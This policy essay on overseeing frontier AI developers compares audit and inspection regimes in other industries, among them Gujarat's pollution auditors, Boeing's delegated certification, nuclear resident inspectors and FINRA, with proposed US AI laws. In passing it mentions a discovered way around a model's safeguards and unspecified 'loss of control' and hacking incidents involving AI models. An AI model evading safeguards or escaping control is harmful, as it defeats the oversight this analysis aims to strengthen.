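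### Leverage used for other ends

People who distrust government control of AI worry more about officials using safety powers for other purposes than about incompetent testers. They most often cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

In 2025, Anthropic signed a contract with the US military worth up to $200 million. The contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whom an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. The designation threatened far more than the contract, because defence contractors risked losing business if they used Claude in military work.

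Anthropic sued in two courts, which initially ruled differently. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for speaking out. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings covered only what should happen during the litigation, and neither settled whether the designation was lawful.

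The Pentagon had a respectable reason to want different terms, because an elected government has a claim to decide how its army operates within the law. It could have bought from another company instead. Calling a domestic supplier a security risk after it refused a contract term is hard to explain as a judgement about security. If officials will use a security label this way, they might also withhold a release permit from a company that refuses their terms.

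The Pentagon used its power as a customer, and CAISI played no part. A law could also forbid a testing agency to consider anything except its test results, but a company would know what the agency could do to it even without a written threat. In the earlier worked example, a three-month delay cost the developer $1.5 billion, more than seven times the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. A company that could afford to lose the contract might still give way if it thought its next model would otherwise spend three extra months in testing. That weakens the argument that firms can safely keep the right to refuse government work while an agency decides on their releases. The powers to buy and to test are formally separate, but they would stay separate in practice only if the agency's officials did not depend on the people doing the buying, and CAISI's officials currently do. Transformer attributes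 Burns's removal as CAISI's director partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, so a quarrel over weapons and surveillance may have contributed to it.

The government also used its leverage in a case that did concern safety. On June 12 the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the stated fear was that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models and that people might use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled both. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called the move unprecedented.

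Amazon had pointed out a way to get past the safeguards. Almost every model has a weakness of this kind, so it mattered how severe this one was, and Axios found that the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge that. A source familiar with the episode thought a standard severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. OpenAI held its own negotiations with several agencies before it released GPT-5.6 widely. Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

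These events weaken the case for opposing government expertise out of fear of government power. The administration blocked one company's models and delayed another's without a licensing law and with little involvement from its own testers. Closing CAISI would have left that power intact and removed some of the few officials who understood the models being blocked. A stronger testing agency could still be misused, but if it had published its rating scale and both companies' results, outsiders could have checked whether Fable's weakness was worse than any in GPT-5.6.

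## What other industries show about self-regulation and outside inspection

The six companies in the September accord will hire their own auditors. Companies in other industries have paid for their own inspections for decades, while some governments have placed public inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants. None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, but their records are good evidence of which arrangements produce honest reports.

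### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year and sent its readings to the state regulator. The rules sensibly required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificates to be revoked for false reports.

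Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
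- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot in smoke), but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors were apparently making up figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspicious.

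Low prices help to explain why. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. An honest auditor would usually have lost money, and a plant could replace an auditor who reported bad news.

False reports of compliance fell by 80% under the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from using better auditors.

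The plants also became cleaner. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the fall is uncertain, because capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

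The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't establish how much each one contributed. The changes probably depend on one another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $20 million from an AI developer over several years and will lose it all by reporting a serious fault. A false report has a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $60 million in other business. The expected cost of lying is therefore $12 million, which is less than the $20 million the auditor would lose by reporting the fault. Spot checks alone would deter lying only if the chance of exposure exceeded one in three. But if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, an honest report no longer puts the $20 million at risk, and a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter lying unless the developer offers a bribe of more than $12 million.

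Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in January 2015. However, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the state had not introduced on-site rechecks, perhaps because of their cost or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states considered the scheme but made no changes. National rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

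Regulators can choose auditors at random and still use their judgment to decide which sites to inspect. In a companion experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits by lottery. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator's staff cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An AI agency could draw auditors by lot but let experienced staff decide which models to examine most closely.

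### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry kept falling, and in 1989 its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, such as continually reducing waste. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

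In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. They had also polluted more than average for their sectors when the programme began, perhaps because the companies with the worst records had the most to gain from the industry association's reputation. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts without doing better than non-members. AI developers' safeguards are also improving quickly, so comparing each company only with its own past would give self-regulation too much credit.

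The statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, but later work reached a more negative conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

Accidents are the main exception. Membership appears to have prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the estimation method. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI developers' voluntary rules will probably protect their own systems and customers better than they protect bystanders.

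In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible change in emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Members hired the certifiers themselves, and the certifiers examined management systems instead of measuring emissions. The September accord resembles this arrangement more than it does the Gujarat trial.

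Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing accident risk. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored the institute's advice. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes depend on outside pressure and impartial checks.

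### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. It has delegated some tasks for decades, because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency could never employ enough people to check every part. In 2019 its acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

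Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer and dealt with them directly. It then adopted a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which it authorised the company, and the company chose and managed the staff. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. It acted on data from one sensor, even though a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. It contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack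 of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The FAA did not understand Boeing's MCAS software well enough to know that it deserved close attention. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know this were unaware of it. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how the system worked. Delegating decisions to Boeing had therefore left the agency less able to judge which ones it could safely delegate.

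Boeing's delegated staff knew more than the FAA, but they still worked for Boeing. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Several delegated employees knew of the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

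More technical staff at the FAA would not have solved everything. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that a House committee found FAA managers had undercut their own experts and sided with Boeing on design issues. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

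The MAX had also met the certification requirements. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told Good Morning America that "it was compliant and not safe". An AI auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could also mistake compliance for safety.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and its specialists advise them directly. Manufacturers face fines for interfering with these employees. Before it delegates work on critical new design features, the agency must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can take control of the aircraft from the pilot.

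Supporters of delegation could cite a committee appointed by the transportation secretary, which had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had helped make American aviation extremely safe. But the reforms don't guarantee that delegated staff are protected from retaliation. An expert panel created by the new law found in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

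Developers' safety teams are in a similar position to Boeing's delegated engineers, but the safety teams have no public duties. A government could make some of their members responsible for reporting test results to a public agency, and protect them legally if managers object. The agency would still need its own specialists to recognise which results matter.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks

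The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally places at least two of its own employees, called resident inspectors, at each operating nuclear power site. They live nearby and work at the plant every day. Regulations give them the same access as ordinary plant employees and forbid the owner from warning staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years and cannot own shares in companies the commission regulates.

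Plant owners pay for most of this system through compulsory fees, but they have no say in who inspects them, and inspectors can write critical reports without risking their salaries. The Gujarat trial similarly kept plant owners from influencing auditors' pay. Industry can therefore pay for independent inspection, provided that companies can't choose the inspector or bargain over the fee.

Even so, resident inspectors missed one of the worst cases of neglect in the industry's history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years the damage developed. The previous autumn, the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, but the commission let the plant run until February.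 Its inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

Examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work with large American banks all year. The comptroller's office gets its funding from compulsory charges on banks and can pay its staff more than most federal agencies can. It normally changes the lead examiner at a large bank every five years. A senior examiner who leaves government must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined.

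These rules address the danger that inspectors who spend years with the same people will adopt their views. In 2009, after the financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotation reduces this danger, but each new examiner has to learn a complicated business from the beginning.

Examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still open, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but not acted forcefully enough. METR's staff now have comparable access at Anthropic, but METR lacks the legal powers those supervisors had.

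### How brokers regulate themselves

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, combines industry funding with government supervision. It is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their firms and punishes violations. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, so a broker who dislikes the rules can't avoid them by leaving. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but the law behind it dates from 1938.

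Member firms provide most of FINRA's money through fees based on their revenue, trading and number of employees. FINRA's own staff examine the firms, and people from outside the industry hold most of the seats on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most rule changes, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its penalties. The SEC can also act against a broker directly if FINRA doesn't.

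FINRA has barred thousands of people from the securities industry, and its public database lets customers look up a broker's disciplinary record. Responsible Care had nothing comparable. But in 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that it and its predecessor had missed chances to stop Allen Stanford's fraud despite warnings from at least five sources. The fraud cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA also failed to detect Bernard Madoff's larger fraud, though he ran it through an advisory business that was largely outside FINRA's authority. The SEC missed that fraud too, despite repeated complaints, so the Madoff case is weak evidence that government inspectors would have done better.

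In a 2019 paper, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers. They found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct found work at another firm within a year. FINRA therefore collected good information about misconduct but often left offenders in the business.

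In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, a private body, probably could not expel a member firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A similar body for AI might need a government agency to oversee it, for constitutional as well as practical reasons.

### What carries over to AI

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who controls the pay | Who can stop the activity |
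|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant and the auditor | State regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | A lottery | The researchers | State regulator |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | The member company | The company and the certifier | Nobody within the programme |
| Boeing before the 2020 law | Boeing, under FAA procedures | Boeing | FAA |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The commission | The commission | The commission |
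| FINRA | FINRA | FINRA | FINRA, subject to SEC review |
| September AI accord | The developer | The developer and the auditor | The developer |

The accord gives the company control in every column, which is a poor sign. But an arrangement that works in one industry may fail in another, and frontier AI differs from all of these industries in at least four ways.

The AI industry has very few firms. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants to match, but a lottery among six AI developers and a handful of qualified auditors would often produce the same pairs. An agency could still assign auditors and change them on a fixed schedule. With so few companies, it could also afford to place inspectors at each one. The success of the nuclear operators' institute is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because its members were not racing one another to release a better product.

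AI systems also change much faster. A textile mill's boiler will be much the same next season, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, that the findings expire when those conditions change, and that a new release or a serious incident trigger a fresh review. Annual audits alone would therefore be a poor fit, while inspectors who work at the company all year can notice changes as they happen.

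AI safety has no agreed measure. In Gujarat, a college could check an auditor's pollution reading by repeating it at the same chimney, and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If two teams disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, one of them may be dishonest, but they may also have asked different questions or differ in skill. Paying auditors to agree with a recheck could teach them to copy each other's methods. Spot checks would work better on factual claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether it tested the version it released, and whether it left out any bad results.

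Finally, there is little accident data. Even if 100 frontier models had operated without a disaster, the true risk could still be close to 3% per model, because at that risk there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. At a 1% risk, the chance would be about 37%. So 100 safe releases would not be enough to clearly distinguish the two risk levels in the earlier example of the three-month delay. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report events such as the summer's hacking incidents even when nobody gets hurt.

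The lesson about choosing and paying auditors still applies despite these differences, because it concerns how auditors earn their living, not what they measure. It may even apply more strongly to AI, since a vague standard gives a compliant auditor more room to be generous without lying outright. Government also needs more expertise of its own for AI. An official with no engineering training can see that a reading is over a numerical limit, but judging a disputed test of a new model takes someone who could have designed the test.

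The lesson about sanctions is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity because the law set a limit on pollution. An AI agency with the same authority but no agreed safety limit would have the kind of discretion that critics of government control fear. That is a reason to begin with penalties for false statements, concealed results and interference with inspectors, since these penalties don't depend on a measure of safety.

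### What inspection can cost

Nuclear power is a strong example for critics of inspection. In 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its first licence to build a power reactor in 34 years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent about $500 million getting its first design certified. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so rules that kept coal plants running in place of reactors may have caused more deaths than they prevented, and the commission's safety record did not include the deaths from coal smoke.

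Cheap gas, weak growth in demand and badly managed construction also stopped reactors from being built, so regulators don't deserve all the blame. But the commission had poor incentives. It charged applicants by the hour, at a recent rate of about $300, so a slow review raised the applicant's bill and cost the agency nothing. A fee fixed in advance, as in the Gujarat trial, would avoid this. In 2024 Congress told the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

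Inspection can also burden small firms. The number of brokerage firms FINRA regulates has fallen from about 5,000 in 2007 to just over 3,300. Mergers and cheaper online trading explain part of the decline, but compliance costs probably contributed.

Most of the delay in the nuclear example came from approval before construction, and little from inspectors at working plants. A government could likewise adopt either one for AI without the other. Twenty resident inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year per developer, less than 1% of the $1.5 billion that a three-month delay cost in the earlier example. The inspectors would also be familiar with a model before its planned release date, so any formal review could be shorter. But they would take up the time of scarce engineers and learn secrets that competitors would pay for. A developer would also be right to worry that an agency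 with permanent staff in the building would keep finding new things for those staff to approve.

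## Proposals for setting and reviewing safety standards

California already requires frontier developers to publish safety information, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Some members of Congress want to add outside assessments and a federal power to stop a release. Developers and researchers have suggested alternatives, including an industry body and compulsory insurance. Nearly all of these plans involve an outside tester, but they differ over who picks the tester and what happens when the developer disputes the result.

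### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before deploying such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report that summarises any assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. But an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage these risks, but they still decide how much risk is acceptable.

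Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but the office will publish anonymised annual summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) states that large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, and that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

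California has few ways to check whether this information is true. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom admitted that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The Carnegie Endowment published a more favourable account in November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer. It defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. A year after the law passed, this checking needs the most work. The report concludes that California must strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents,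 and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some basic matters as undecided, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, shortens the deadline for reporting a critical incident to 72 hours. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The states' more ambitious attempts to regulate AI have failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

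### The bills in Congress

Press reports use several names for what is largely one proposal. In early June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Both versions rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to check developers. Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law passed the House science committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

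None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

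*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revision with two stronger proposals that appeared in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government safety standards. Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal standards.

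None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones, in a statement included in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Developers who supported the July bill because they wanted uniform rules have less to gain from the new one.

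### Seven designs compared

The table covers these bills and the main alternatives. Several are only outlines, so some cells describe how the design would most likely work.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who chooses and pays the tester | Access | Who can stop a release | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency (SAFE AI Act draft) | The agency | Government evaluators | The government | Required by law | Commerce secretary | Courts |
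| Licensed IVOs (July FRONTIER Act) | Congress, in general terms | The IVO | The developer | Required by law | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | The secretary, then courts |
| Industry body under government supervision | The body, with an agency's approval | The body or its auditors | The body, from members' fees | A condition of membership | The body or the agency | The body, the agency, then courts |
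| Private auditors | Company policy, law and industry practice | An audit organisation | Usually the developer | By agreement | The developer | Nobody |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer | A condition of cover | The insurer, by refusing cover | Depends on the law |
| Review by rival developers | Each rival | Rivals | Not specified | A week or two before release | The developer, with government as a last resort | Nobody |
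| Assessors inside the company | The developer | METR and others | The developer | By contract | The developer | Nobody |

### A public agency with its own testers

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to giving one public body the power to set a standard, test models against it and stop a release. Government evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before it released them. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would address some of the harm to bystanders that developers can now ignore.

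It is also the only bill that deals directly with the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep people involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

Amodei has asked for something similar. His September plan mainly needs the government to help companies coordinate, since competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, and to negotiate with authoritarian countries. The SAFE AI Act draft could provide the domestic part, including the legal limits on pace that he called for in November, but an American agency could not slow down a Chinese laboratory.

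The best objection is that officials would not understand the models well enough. Elon Musk told The Economist that somebody in government who "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would struggle to know what should be released (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Government testers have already found flaws that skilled developers missed, which is a good answer in principle, but the Commerce Department's testing centre still has too few staff and too little independence to do this job. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers that dangerously slow, but an agency that had to recruit dozens of experts would probably need much of that time.

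### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University developed the idea behind IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". The government decides what safety outcome it wants and licenses private bodies, which compete to check whether developers achieve it. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she says she prefers this approach to simply giving CAISI more money, because nobody yet knows when a model has been tested enough to count as safe, and the few organisations working on the problem depend on whatever access they can negotiate. If the law required verification, she argues, investors and engineers would have a reason to build better tests. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, adds that licensing verifiers keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

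The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from July, shows how this would work. It sets up two outside checks, with thresholds measured over the previous three years:

- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

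The second check improves on the September accord, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

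The bill also defines an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, whether or not it injured anyone, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The summer's hacking incidents would probably have qualified. However, the 72 hours would start only when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened, so Anthropic could still have had nothing to report until it searched its old test runs.

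Under the safety standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares releasing the model with never releasing it, but most real disputes are about whether to release it now or make it safer first. A model can therefore pass even when delaying its release would be better. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, the model's expected harm was $3 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were worth $4 billion, even though waiting would have avoided $2 billion of that harm at a cost of $1.5 billion.

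Critics mainly object that the developer picks and pays the IVO. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Under the July bill, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But it would still depend on the industry for money, because its fees would come from a handful of very large developers. Gujarat's pollution auditors reported what the plants wanted even though they too could lose their certificates. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the risk of being sued would give them little reason to avoid careless assessments.

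Supporters could accept this objection and change little else in the bill. If the Commerce Department assigned the IVOs and paid them from a levy on developers, the IVOs would no longer depend on pleasing their clients.

Licensing also fails to remove the need for government expertise. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that a government can only tell whether private auditors get valid results by running its own tests. The July bill would require the department to find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing the IVO, and somebody without technical training could not honestly make that finding.

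Several states have considered weaker versions of the idea. California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, failed this session. Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot programme that lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Certification would help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

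### An industry body under government supervision

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Under his plan, as summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, so a developer can evidently support both the Act and a standards body.

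Thomas had worked out a similar plan in April. Congress would make membership of the body compulsory and create an agency to supervise it. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. Small rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need the agency's approval. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement, companies could agree on safety rules without breaking competition law. That would provide some of the legal help Amodei asked for, and a company that took more time over safety would no longer lose customers to a rival that took less.

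Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining "safe". They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, prefer verifiers outside any industry-run organisation (Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*). Fathom helped develop the IVO model, so they are defending their own proposal.

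Thomas replies that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would make some of this lobbying public. The body would have perhaps a dozen members, so the supervising agency could also watch each one closely. But a dozen companies that all hold board seats could easily agree on standards that suit them. The agency would need enough skill to see when a rule was too weak, and enough political support to reject it.

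### Auditors, resident assessors and rivals

Other proposals could start without a new law, but they would leave the developer in charge of the release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most developed plan for private auditors. It defines four assurance levels, based on how far an audit depends on what the company chose to reveal. The first roughly matches the best current practice. The second requires more private information and covers the whole company, including its internal use of models. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but the third and fourth are not feasible yet. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Under the September accord, a company could hire an auditor without the public knowing the level of the audit.

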